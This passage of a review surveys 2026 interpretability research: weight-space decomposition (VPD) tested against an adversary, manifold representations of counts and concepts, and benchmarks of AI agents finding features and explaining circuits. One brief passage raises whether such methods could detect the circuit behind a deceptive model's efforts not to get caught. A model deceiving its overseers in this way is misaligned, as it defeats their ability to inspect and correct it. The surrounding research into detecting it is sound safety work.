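The subcomponents add up to nearly the whole model. The result in the last row is weaker. When only the supposedly needed parts are kept, the model performs as poorly as one trained with about an eighth of the compute. The SAE with 16 million features did about as badly on GPT-4, but it replaced the activations at one layer, while VPD covers all four layers of a far smaller model.

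The adversary did much more damage. The researchers measured it by KL divergence, which is 0 when two models make identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 adjustments by the adversary, 3.84 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. Removing every decomposed weight gives about 67. So removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts nearly destroys the model. Noise in single texts is not a good explanation, because the adversary had to use the same removals on 128 texts at once. Bushnaq and colleagues think decompositions can be made much more robust, but they don't know how robust one must be before explanations of single outputs can safely be combined.

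### Transcoders and feature splitting

Bart Bussmann, whose Claude agents had worked on Chanin's benchmark, trained the transcoders that VPD was compared with. The test replaced all four of the model's blocks of neurons at once. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's activations. This held for three ways of counting parts.

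The comparison favored VPD, which trains on the model's final output. When transcoders were also trained on that output, the best of them did better than VPD, with one raising the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But these transcoders worked well only in the conditions they had trained in. Those trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by about 3 when they received input from transcoders in earlier layers. Others had learned to compensate for the errors of earlier transcoders and failed when those errors were absent. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 across these conditions, so it is more consistent than the transcoders, though not more accurate than the best of them.

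The researchers also tested for feature splitting. An SAE or transcoder with a larger dictionary tends to replace one general feature with several narrow ones, so the number of features depends partly on the chosen dictionary size. VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents whether it had room for half the usual number or four times as many, while the transcoders used nearly all the space available. Among the features of a small transcoder, 57% had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times as large. The equivalent figure for VPD was 2.7%.

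The 2.7% is weaker evidence than the stable count, because VPD's subcomponents often have no close match in another run. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and paired each subcomponent with its most similar counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for what they write and 0.52 for what they read. Untrained subcomponents score about 0.13, and ordinary single-layer transcoders 0.81. Different runs therefore produce different subcomponents, though in similar numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, the four criteria don't determine a single set of mechanisms, and researchers who interpret one run are choosing one of several possible accounts.

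### Attention across several heads

Researchers have usually treated each attention head as one unit, although a layer can spread a computation over several heads. VPD decomposes a layer's matrices without dividing them by head, so a subcomponent can span several heads.

An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from that token and earlier ones to determine how much attention each receives. In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens. Both are needed on more than 96% of tokens, and both have substantial weights in several heads. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating other query subcomponents had no distinguishable effect. This is good evidence that one behavior spans several heads, so a study of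 any single head would have found only part of it.

Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and, through a matching key, attends to earlier uses of the word "it". The pair detects phrases like "it is", but only crudely, since a verb late in a text often attends to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

The adversary was most clearly useful when the researchers traced whole circuits. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". A search for the smallest sufficient circuit found six subcomponents. Some carry from "princess" to "lost" the information that a princess is female, and others detect a verb that a pronoun could follow. With only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

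The circuit did better than the whole model, but it had left out the parts that favor other words. When an adversary could partly switch the omitted subcomponents back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, with a worst-case probability of 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues believe much published work on circuits has the same fault, because researchers rarely test their circuits against deliberately harmful combinations.

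### Editing the model by hand

If a subcomponent reads one thing and writes another, a researcher should be able to change what it writes. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in one matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and rarely to a colon elsewhere. They edited one of the six so that it writes the direction for the letter "o", with the aim that the model would turn emoticons into surprised faces.

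The edit worked, with some side effects. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a matrix. LoRA trained on 947 examples beat the manual edit, changing unrelated predictions less. With 10 examples, LoRA disrupted predictions less than the manual edit did around the emoticon, but more elsewhere. The researchers say they cherry-picked the task because the model had subcomponents devoted to it. The edit shows that researchers can use a subcomponent's description to change the model, but not yet that this is the best way to do so.

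### Targeted decomposition

Scaling is the main practical obstacle. VPD has to train the subcomponents, the importance predictor and the adversary together, and leading language models are several orders of magnitude larger than the one it decomposed. Nobody knows the correct decomposition of such a large model, so an expensive run could fail without anyone noticing.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the compute needed by decomposing only what a model uses on chosen texts. Subcomponents trained on those texts alone reproduce the right outputs there, but their effect on other text is unconstrained, and ablating them damages the model's outputs on unrelated text. The method therefore also trains on ordinary text. On the chosen texts, the adversary can remove the remainder Δ, so the subcomponents must produce the right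 outputs without it. On ordinary text, Δ always stays on and handles everything the chosen texts don't use.

They first chose CSS, the code that styles web pages, and used the model that VPD had already decomposed. They found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the computing operations of the full decomposition. A model made of these alone predicted CSS roughly as the original did and failed on every other language tested. One subcomponent responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

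Vigouroux and Sharkey then moved to a model with 12 layers and 85 million parameters, not counting those that represent words. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They found the subcomponents specific to each line and swapped what two pairs of them write, without changing what they read. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and most other predictions barely changed. This is a stricter test than ablation because training had never rewarded subcomponents for surviving rewiring. They tried the swap only on these two pairs.

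The researchers acknowledge that short memorized phrases are an easy target, and general knowledge will be harder to edit. If a network does the same job in two ways, the method may find only one and leave the other in the remainder. Someone also has to choose texts that cover the whole behavior of interest, a human decision that full decomposition doesn't need.

### What language models did

Language models played a small part in the VPD work. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled 10,000 subcomponents in about eight words each, using up to 30 examples per subcomponent. The labels were useful but incomplete. When the researchers traced the princess circuit by hand, they noticed that one subcomponent matters when the model is about to predict an object pronoun, which its label didn't mention.

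The researchers also used a language model to test how coherent the units were. Given several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, the model had to pick out the one that doesn't. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features, but only after the researchers discarded importances below 0.1.

These models answered preset questions and didn't plan experiments. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report using agents to test components or compare them with alternative units. They hope to automate circuit tracing, which would suit agents well because software can check a proposed circuit against the adversary.

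### Mechanisms that are always in use

VPD can separate two mechanisms only if the network sometimes uses one without the other. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and say that otherwise nobody could divide it into functional parts.

One critic asked whether this holds for the circuits that matter most. The circuit behind a deceptive character's efforts not to get caught might be active on one token in 10,000 during pretraining, and far more often after later training if it were driving the model's behavior.

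One of the VPD researchers replied that the method can find mechanisms in constant use, such as the pair of subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens, but would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if all of them were active on every token. Circuits that are active often, but not on every token, should be separable in theory, but the researcher didn't know whether the current version could separate them in practice.

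The attention example supports only part of this reply. It shows that VPD can find a behavior that is nearly always active, but not that it can separate several such behaviors. A fairer test would be a small artificial network with a few constantly active circuits, built so that the right answer is known. The adversary can't test this, because it removes only what the program has marked as unneeded. If the program marked everything as needed, the adversary could remove only the remainder, and only the penalty on importance would count against that result. People added that penalty because they expect few parts to matter at once.

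## Manifolds: when features turn out to be pieces of a curve

Neurons, features and parameter components all divide a network into separate parts, which are awkward for describing a quantity that changes gradually, such as the length of a line of text. Researchers at Anthropic ran into this problem when studying how a language model decides where to end a line. They began with ten separate features and ended up describing them as pieces of one curve.

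### Counting characters in a line

Many texts in a model's training data, such as old emails and source code, have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line will break. People can see how much room is left on a line, but a model receives only tokens, which don't indicate how many characters they contain.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, does this. In one example, the limit is 50 characters per line, and the last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model starts a new line. When the atomic number is 50 instead, adding a space and "tin" brings the line to only 46, so the model writes the word on the same line.

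The researchers started with 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. Two features were active on the word "called". One fires when the line has about 35 to 55 characters, and the other when it has about 45 to 65. The researchers found ten features of this kind, with overlapping ranges that get wider as the count rises. Features tile a continuous quantity when each covers a stretch of it.

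To see what these features were tiling, the researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks.

To test whether the model uses the curve in its computation, the researchers intervened on it. Ablating the six dimensions substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations for a count of 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Some of the attention heads involved in counting also respond to "@@", a marker in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum text disrupted the line break, while most of the 180 two-character strings they tried did not.

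### Comparing two counts by rotation

The model represents the width of earlier lines on a similar curve. To detect whether the current line is nearly full, it has to compare the line's length so far with that width. Certain attention heads do this by rotating one curve relative to the other.

Suppose both curves were the same circle, with 2 degrees per character. A width of 50 would be at 100 degrees and a count of 42 at 84. If a head rotated every count forward by 16 degrees, 42 would line up with 50, and the head would attend most strongly to the previous line break when eight characters were left. The same rotation would work for a count of 72 in a line of 80. In Haiku's residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head's weights transform them, the similarity is close to 1 for counts slightly below the width.

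This wouldn't work if the count and the width were each a position along a single direction. The head could then only multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep growing with either one instead of peaking near the end of the line.

One head can't represent the number of characters left precisely enough, because its output is about the same for 5 as for 17. Several heads turn the curve by different amounts, and their combined output separates all the values. Later in the model, the representations of the number of characters left and the length of the next word are at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

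### Why the curve is bent

A model could give each count from 1 to 150 its own direction, but that would take 150 dimensions. Placing all the counts along a single direction would take only one, but with equal spacing the point for 150 would have to be 150 times as far from the origin as the point for 1. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations, which makes such differences in length hard to use.

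A circle needs two dimensions and keeps every point at the same distance from the origin. On a circle of radius 1, 150 evenly spaced counts are 2.4 degrees apart, so the distance between neighbors is only 0.04. Suppose a second circle, in two more dimensions, goes around five times as fast, and both circles are shrunk equally so that every point stays at distance 1 from the origin. The distance between neighbors rises to 0.15, which makes them much easier to tell apart. However, the combined curve has ripples, so similarity no longer falls steadily as counts get further apart. Counts that are 30 apart share the same position on the second circle and have a cosine similarity of 0.65, while counts only 15 apart have a cosine similarity of −0.10.

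Haiku's curve has the same pattern. The similarity between two counts falls as they get further apart, becomes negative and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its near neighbors and repels the rest. They conclude that these ripples are the best compromise between using few dimensions and keeping the counts distinguishable.

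### Many features or one curve

The ten features and the curve describe the same activations, apart from small reconstruction errors. But a feature-based explanation has to list how each count feature interacts with each width feature, which would be 100 pairs if there were ten of each. A curve-based explanation needs only one rotation per head. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the feature-based explanation a "complexity tax".

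A common test would have missed the curve. The researchers trained a linear probe to read the count off a single direction, and it explained 98.5% of the variance. By that measure a single direction looks like an excellent unit, but the model couldn't do the rotation with only one direction.

Before finding the curve, Gurnee and colleagues tried to manage without features. They failed because they were looking for a single direction and didn't know that the model represents the count and the width separately. The features were confusing too, since dozens of them seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text they had wrapped at known widths. The researchers suspect that better automatic labels and agents would have sped this up.

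To plot the curve, someone also had to sort the activations by character count. The main obstacle to using manifolds as a general unit is that researchers can't sort activations by a variable they haven't thought of.

### How SAEs divide a manifold

In April 2026, a team led from Goodfire looked for a way around that obstacle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) assume that activations are sums of points on several manifolds. An ordinary feature is then the special case where the manifold is a straight line. They admit that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has shown that these shapes meet the strict mathematical definition.

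An SAE could represent the days of the week, which lie on a loop, in three ways:

- Capture: the same few features fire for every day and act as coordinates.
- Shattering: each feature fires for only one part of the loop.
- Dilution: overlapping groups of features fire for different days, with far more features than the loop needs.

Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. As they let the SAE use more features at once, it went from shattering to capture to dilution. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs of five designs all showed dilution. For calendar years, some features fired on years with the same last digit, and others on years in the same decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a temperature manifold where one feature is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another has a label about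 extreme heat. Both labels may be right, but neither mentions a temperature scale.

Individual features also matched poorly from one SAE to another, but the combined activity of the features on any given manifold was very consistent. This is some of the best evidence that the manifold is the more stable unit. The line-breaking study is a partial exception, because crosscoders of different sizes divided the character count into nearly the same ranges.

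### Regrouping the pieces with an Ising model

To find manifolds without labels, researchers have to work out which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colors, days and temperature. Neither the cosine similarity of the features' directions nor the correlation between their activation strengths separated the three groups. Features that cover different parts of a curve need not point in similar directions, and they may rarely fire together.

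Two measures worked well. One was how often a feature fires when another does. The other came from the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It treats each feature as a switch *s* that is either on (+1) or off (−1), and gives each pattern of switches a probability proportional to

exp(Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ + Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ).

The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* fires overall. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ measures the direct tie between features *i* and *j* after the model accounts for all the others. With two features and both values of *h* at zero, a coupling of −1 would put them in opposite states 88% of the time. In a larger set, "snow" and "skiing" might fire together only because both go with "winter". The model can then assign positive couplings to the two pairs that include "winter" and leave the coupling between "snow" and "skiing" near zero.

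A strong negative coupling also counts as a link, since two features that tend not to activate together may cover different parts of one curve. Software groups the features by the strength of their couplings and keeps a group if its activations lie mostly in a few dimensions.

In Llama, this method recovered the manifolds for temperature, colors and political bias. It also found one that the researchers hadn't known about, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise measurements in scientific text are. They steered the model along the manifolds for temperature, age, years, colors and days, but report no such test for the new one, so it isn't clear whether the model uses it.

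The method needs no labels to find a group, but people made many choices before it ran. They supplied a trained SAE with 32,768 features, from one layer, and decided to ignore how strongly each feature fires. They also chose a model that considers only pairs of features, a clustering algorithm, and the check for low dimension. To know that a recovered group was about temperature, they needed 150 prompts they had written from a template, each with a different number of degrees. Someone also had to recognize what the new group was about.

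Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround. Groups are least well defined under dilution, which is what they found in real SAEs.

### Building manifolds into the extractor

The next step was an extractor designed to find manifolds from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses block-sparse featurizers, which group directions into blocks and keep only the few most active blocks for each input. Directions within a block can combine in any amounts, including negative ones. An ordinary SAE feature can't be negative, so two features at right angles cover only a quarter of a circle, while a block of two directions covers all of it.

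On artificial manifolds, the blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for a standard SAE. This is unsurprising because the data was built from manifolds, just as SAE benchmarks are built on the assumption of straight directions.

The results on real vision models are better evidence. In DINOv3, blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did, even after counting the information needed to record positions inside each block. When given 16-dimensional blocks, the featurizer typically used only two to four of the dimensions.

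In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun also returned to InceptionV1's curve detectors and found that all of them read from one continuous manifold. They use the same block to explain why some curve neurons respond again after a turn of 180 degrees instead of 360, which had long been a puzzle. These neurons read a component of the block that repeats twice per rotation.

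Cammarata, Tigges, Bushnaq and Sharkey co-wrote *Structuring Sparsity* with others, but have promoted neurons or parameter components elsewhere. These positions may be compatible, since a set of weights could produce a manifold in the activations and a set of neurons could read it.

### Steering along a curve or a straight line

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compare manifolds with single directions more directly in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, then fitted one curve through the average activations for each answer and another through the model's output probabilities. If the activation curve matters, distances along it should match distances along the output curve.

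| Concept | Correlation, measured along the curve | Correlation, measured in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They then steered the model from one answer to another. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent and sometimes went to unrelated words.

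The steering result is unsurprising, because the researchers drew the curve through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, and activations typical of Wednesday should make the model answer "Wednesday". Their reverse test is stronger evidence. They searched for activations that would move the outputs through the days in a natural way, and the activations they found roughly followed the curve.

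People chose all these concepts, and chose ones with a known order. The test supports manifolds for such concepts but doesn't show how much of the model they cover.

### Where the proposal weakens

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tried to extend the line-breaking result to other ordered quantities in three open models. They studied how deeply brackets are nested, how far Python code is indented, a table cell's row and column, and the order of magnitude of numbers in ordinary text.

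For brackets and table columns, one dimension captured more than 90% of the variation between average activations. Indentation needed two or three dimensions, and table rows needed between one and four. Numeric magnitude needed four or five, and its averages followed no clear order. The SAE features for magnitude fired erratically as the numbers grew, and none of the top 20 rose or fell steadily.

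Bassi and Tomar count brackets as a success and magnitude as a failure, but their measures don't fully support that contrast. If one dimension captures nearly everything, a straight direction may be enough, without a curve. In one of the models, the average activations for bracket depths 2 to 10 were almost identical and only depth 0 stood out, so the direction may mostly separate "no brackets" from "some brackets". The main evidence against a magnitude manifold is the lack of order. Needing several dimensions doesn't count against one, because the character-count curve takes up six. The absence of features that rise or fall steadily also proves little, because a feature that covers the middle of a curve should rise and then fall.

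If a model's representations of numbers look disorganized, that might mean only that the researchers sorted the numbers by the wrong variable. For example, a model that stores numbers on circles could look disorganized to someone who sorts them by powers of ten. Goodfire (2026) describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers.

The ablations in the study have a similar limit. For indentation in the smallest model, swapping the three main dimensions between examples cut a probe's accuracy from 93% to 43%, while swapping random dimensions made no difference. This shows that those three dimensions contain information about indentation, but Bassi and Tomar did not test whether the swap changed what the models wrote.

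*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) looked for a curve representing the release years of songs, films and books in Llama 2-7b. The method takes labeled examples and searches for functions of the year that are easy to read from the activations, such as one that is high for the 1970s and low otherwise. Together the functions trace out a curve, even though the activations also contain other information about each work. The curve roughly separated the decades, and a similar surface for places in the United States separated many of the states.

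Adding the curve's vector for a chosen year made the model more likely to give a release date near that year. The effect varied with the target year and the layer, dropping sharply after layer 15 and disappearing by layer 20. Modell compared the steered model with the unsteered one, so the experiment doesn't show that a curve steers better than a straight direction. His method also needs people to supply the concept and its labels. He used 29,503 works, and estimates that leading models might need tens of thousands of examples for each concept.

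### The experiment nobody has run

| Task | Line breaking (Gurnee and colleagues) | Regrouping SAE features (Bhalla and colleagues) | Block-sparse featurizers (Fel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose the unit | People, after the features suggested a curve | People | People |
| Find candidates | Fixed algorithm for the features, people for the curve | Fixed algorithms | Fixed algorithm |
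| Design the tests | People | People | People |
| Say what a candidate represents | People | People | People |

None of these studies reports using agents, and no published study has had agents test manifolds against features or neurons at scale. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), agents search a fixed dictionary of more than 131,000 features for single features that match a concept. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) comes closer because its algorithm groups SAE features by language, but it doesn't compare these groups with another kind of unit. Goodfire said in May that it was developing agents to study computations on manifolds.

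Such a test could begin with thousands of candidate groups from the Ising method or a block-sparse featurizer, mixed with groups of features picked at random. An agent that didn't know where a group came from would either name a variable that orders the group or reject the group. Other agents would describe the same activations as a list of separate features and as a list of neurons. Software would score all the descriptions on new text and on how well they predict the effects of steering.

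To test the curve itself, the agent would have to make predictions for values it had not seen. If it had worked out a temperature curve from texts about 50, 60, 80 and 90 degrees, it would have to predict the activations for 70 degrees and what the model would write when steered to that point on the curve. If a list of features predicted these just as well in the same number of words, there would be little reason to prefer the manifold. The two descriptions need the same word limit because a long enough list of features can approximate any curve.

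## How well agents find features and explain circuits

Before agents can compare one kind of unit with another, they have to be good at the simpler job of investigating a unit that people have already chosen. Several studies from 2026 measured how well they do this. Some asked an agent to find or describe a feature, and others asked it to explain what each part of a known circuit does. The agents often produced useful answers, but the researchers usually had to score them against earlier human answers, some of which turned out to be doubtful.

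### Finding a feature for a concept

In *SAEScientist-Bench* (September 2026), an agent receives the name of a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and has to find the feature that best represents it in a dictionary of 131,072 features. The features come from Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, three of which appear at both of the layers studied.

The agent writes up to 64 texts at a time. Software then returns either the features that fire most strongly on each text or the activations of any features the agent names. To find a feature for Portuguese, for example, an agent might try a Portuguese sentence, its Spanish translation and an English sentence about Portugal. When it has finished, it submits one feature. The researchers test that feature on 20 texts the agent has never seen: eight that express the concept, eight that are easy to confuse with it and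 four unrelated ones. The feature gets three scores:

- **Rank** compares how prominent the feature is with a reference feature chosen by experts. The researchers find each feature's average position among all the features that fire on the eight matching texts. They double the expert feature's position, divide by the sum of the two positions and multiply by 100. Equal prominence gives 100, and the maximum is 200.
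- **Activation** measures selectivity. The researchers pair every matching text with every other text and find the share of pairs in which the feature fires more strongly on the matching one. They double this share, subtract 1 and multiply by 100. A feature that is right in 84 of the 96 pairs scores 75, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.
- **Steering** measures the effect on what Gemma writes. The researchers steer Gemma with the feature while it answers 20 ordinary requests, and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how much of the concept appears. The score is the gain over the better of two controls (no steering and a random direction), as a percentage of the maximum rating.

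The overall score is the average of the three. Ten agent configurations attempted every task three times.

| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 65.04 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
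| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest) | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

The top three scores are too close to rank, because they differ by about as much as they varied from run to run. The best agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that fire on the right texts, but the best steering score by an agent was only a little over half the experts'.

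The agents in *SAEScientist-Bench* only had a tool that measured activations, so they couldn't try steering with a feature before submitting it. Their low steering scores show that a selective feature often steers badly. The paper presents these scores as a weakness in how agents test causes, but it didn't measure how well agents would choose features if they could test steering first.

The experts also had an advantage on selectivity. For most concepts, people chose the expert feature using the 20 evaluation texts, so its near-perfect Activation score is unsurprising.

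### Misread measurements

Some agents designed a good test and then misread the result. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote a Portuguese text and translated it into Spanish and English. It then submitted a feature that had fired at 3.81 on the Portuguese, 1.19 on the Spanish and 4.50 on the English. The run's overall score was 13.9.

GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature that responds to clinical symptoms. It wrote the right control text, a medical history of a married, non-smoking accountant that mentions no symptoms. Its leading candidate fired on this text at 70.25, but GLM-5.2 dismissed the activation as negligible in its report and submitted the feature. When the researchers steered Gemma with the feature and asked it to introduce itself in two sentences, Gemma wrote that it was a 32-year-old man with a history of hypertension and diabetes. The feature seems to respond to the format of clinical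 notes rather than to symptoms.

The same agents could also reason well. While looking for a cat feature, Opus 5 found one that fired at 32.92 on a sentence about a pet cat. It then tested "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", on which the feature fired at 44.00 and 24.54. Opus 5 concluded that the feature detects the letters "cat" and chose the expert feature instead, which fired at 30.96, 1.27 and 0 on the same three texts.

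Running more tests did not reliably improve scores. Kimi K3 wrote about 39 texts per task and ranked first, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 115 and ranked seventh. Agents with similar scores also differed in how carefully they checked their search results. In 21 of its 60 runs, Sonnet 5 had the expert feature among its search results but never tested it directly. Opus 5 did this in only five runs, though their scores differed by less than half a point.

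### When the expert feature is the weaker choice

In one of its Portuguese runs, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that perfectly separated Portuguese texts from the others. The feature also steered Gemma into Portuguese slightly better than the expert feature, scoring 88.75 against 85.00. But it fired weakly, with an average position of about 643rd against 13th for the expert feature, so its Rank score was 100 × 26 / 656, or about 4. That lowered its overall score to 64, compared with 95 for the expert feature.

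Sol's tests had revealed a fault in the experts' feature, which Sol saw only as one unnamed candidate among others. The experts' feature fired more strongly on an English passage about the Portuguese language (33.67) than on a passage written in Portuguese (20.96). Sol's feature didn't fire on the English passage at all. Someone who wants to detect Portuguese text might reasonably prefer Sol's choice, but it gets a lower Rank score because it is less prominent than the experts' choice.

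Real estate listings are a similar case. None of the nine runs by three agents chose the expert feature. The feature they chose most often had more than twice the expert feature's steering effect (0.900 of the maximum, against 0.394), but it was less selective, and about a third of the steered outputs were broken. The expert features are a strong baseline, but it is possible to find better ones.

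### Improving a description

An agent can also start with a feature and try to improve its description. InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (May 2026), begins with a description written in one pass. It writes texts that should and shouldn't activate the feature, measures the feature's activation on them, and revises the description up to four times. It then ranks all the versions on seven measures.

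A revised version came first for 64% of features when the system ran on GPT-4o mini, 79% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% on Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures partly reflect the number of revisions, since up to four competed against one original. If all five versions were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. With Claude, the original won for 17% of features and each round of revision for between 17% and 23%, close to the 20% expected by chance.

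The measures are also noisy. For one feature, two revisions describe informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, in almost the same words. Texts that should have activated the feature scored 2.53 standard deviations above the controls in the test of the first revision, but 0.72 below them in the test of the second. A fairer test would compare the original with one revision, chosen in advance, on the same new texts.

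Still, revision clearly helped with that feature. The original description, which was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology, didn't mention French, but all four revisions did.

InterpAgent can also search for units. In a small model trained on Python code, it looked for neurons that distinguish 16 kinds of syntax. In under two minutes it found two of the four neurons that researchers had identified by hand in about a day. One of the neurons it missed fires on both single and double quotation marks. The people who set up the search had put these in separate categories, so the neuron didn't stand out in either.

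### Explaining published circuits

A circuit is harder to explain than a feature because its parts work together. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent six circuits that people had already found and explained.

Two of the circuits, in different models, complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the published explanation, some attention heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence while others stop the model from repeating "John". The agent had to work out what each head does.

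The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and studied one component at a time. It could see which words a head attends to and which next words its output favors. It could also replace that output with the head's output on a different text, which is called activation patching. In each round it read the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and designed experiments to distinguish them. For example, it tried "Sarah talked to" to test whether one head responds only to giving. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. Claude then grouped components that seemed to do the same job, and GPT-5 matched each description to a published one.

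In a one-shot system used for comparison, Claude wrote a description straight away from a fixed set of results from the same tools. This system did about as well as the agent, so the freedom to choose experiments brought no consistent gain. Neither system consistently matched the published explanations.

One possible reason is that the agent's extra work couldn't raise its score. GPT-5 only had to pick which of two to seven published descriptions was closest to the agent's, so a rough description could get full credit. After testing sentences about companies, the agent concluded that one of the name-copying heads works for people's names but not for companies. If correct, this is a useful addition to the published account, but it couldn't earn extra credit.

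### Memory and guesswork

The agent may also have already memorized some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by number and described what they do. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit. This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during the experiments that it recognized the task, most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper, and it still made mistakes.

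Another circuit tracks which object is in each box. Claude said it did not know the research on this circuit, but then guessed an explanation broadly similar to the published one. Such guesses can be right without any evidence from the network, because there are a limited number of sensible ways to do the task.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on its experiments by mixing the real results with shuffled copies. Performance dropped sharply only when the mixture was more than 70% noise. Suppose a head gives "Mary" an attention of 0.8. At 60% noise, the true peak shrinks to about 0.32, and a false peak of about 0.48 appears on some other word. The false peak would mislead an agent that looked at only one text. But shuffling would tend to put it on a different word in each text, so an agent that compared several texts could still find the real pattern. The agent could also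 have ignored the numbers and relied on memory, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The drop at higher noise shows, though, that memory wasn't enough by itself.

Opus 4.1 is now several generations old. Newer models are probably better at interpreting results, but their training data probably also includes more published circuits.

### Where the published explanation was doubtful

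Some of the disagreements counted against the agent even though the published label was at least partly wrong. For example, one head in the language model Pythia-160M was known as a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is a lot for one position among many, so the label has some basis, but it doesn't describe what the head does most of the time.

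They found more doubtful labels in the circuit that tracks objects in boxes. The researchers who first studied this circuit had described 40 heads as fetching the correct object. Across 500 examples, one of these heads attended most strongly to the correct object 90% of the time, and another did so only 2% of the time. A third head's output favored a wrong object most strongly in 66% of cases.

Agents can therefore help correct human descriptions, though in these cases the agent's disagreement only raised the question, and people ran the larger tests that answered it. The cases also show that agreement with people is a poor measure of quality, because an agent that had memorized "previous-token head" would have scored higher than one that examined the head and reported what it found.

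### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swap the weights that determine where each head attends, and separately those that determine what it writes, then average the two changes in the predictions. This average is the distance between the two heads, and a distance of 0 means the swaps made no difference.

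A good grouping should put heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The researchers measure this with the silhouette score,

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is a head's average distance to its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.4, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

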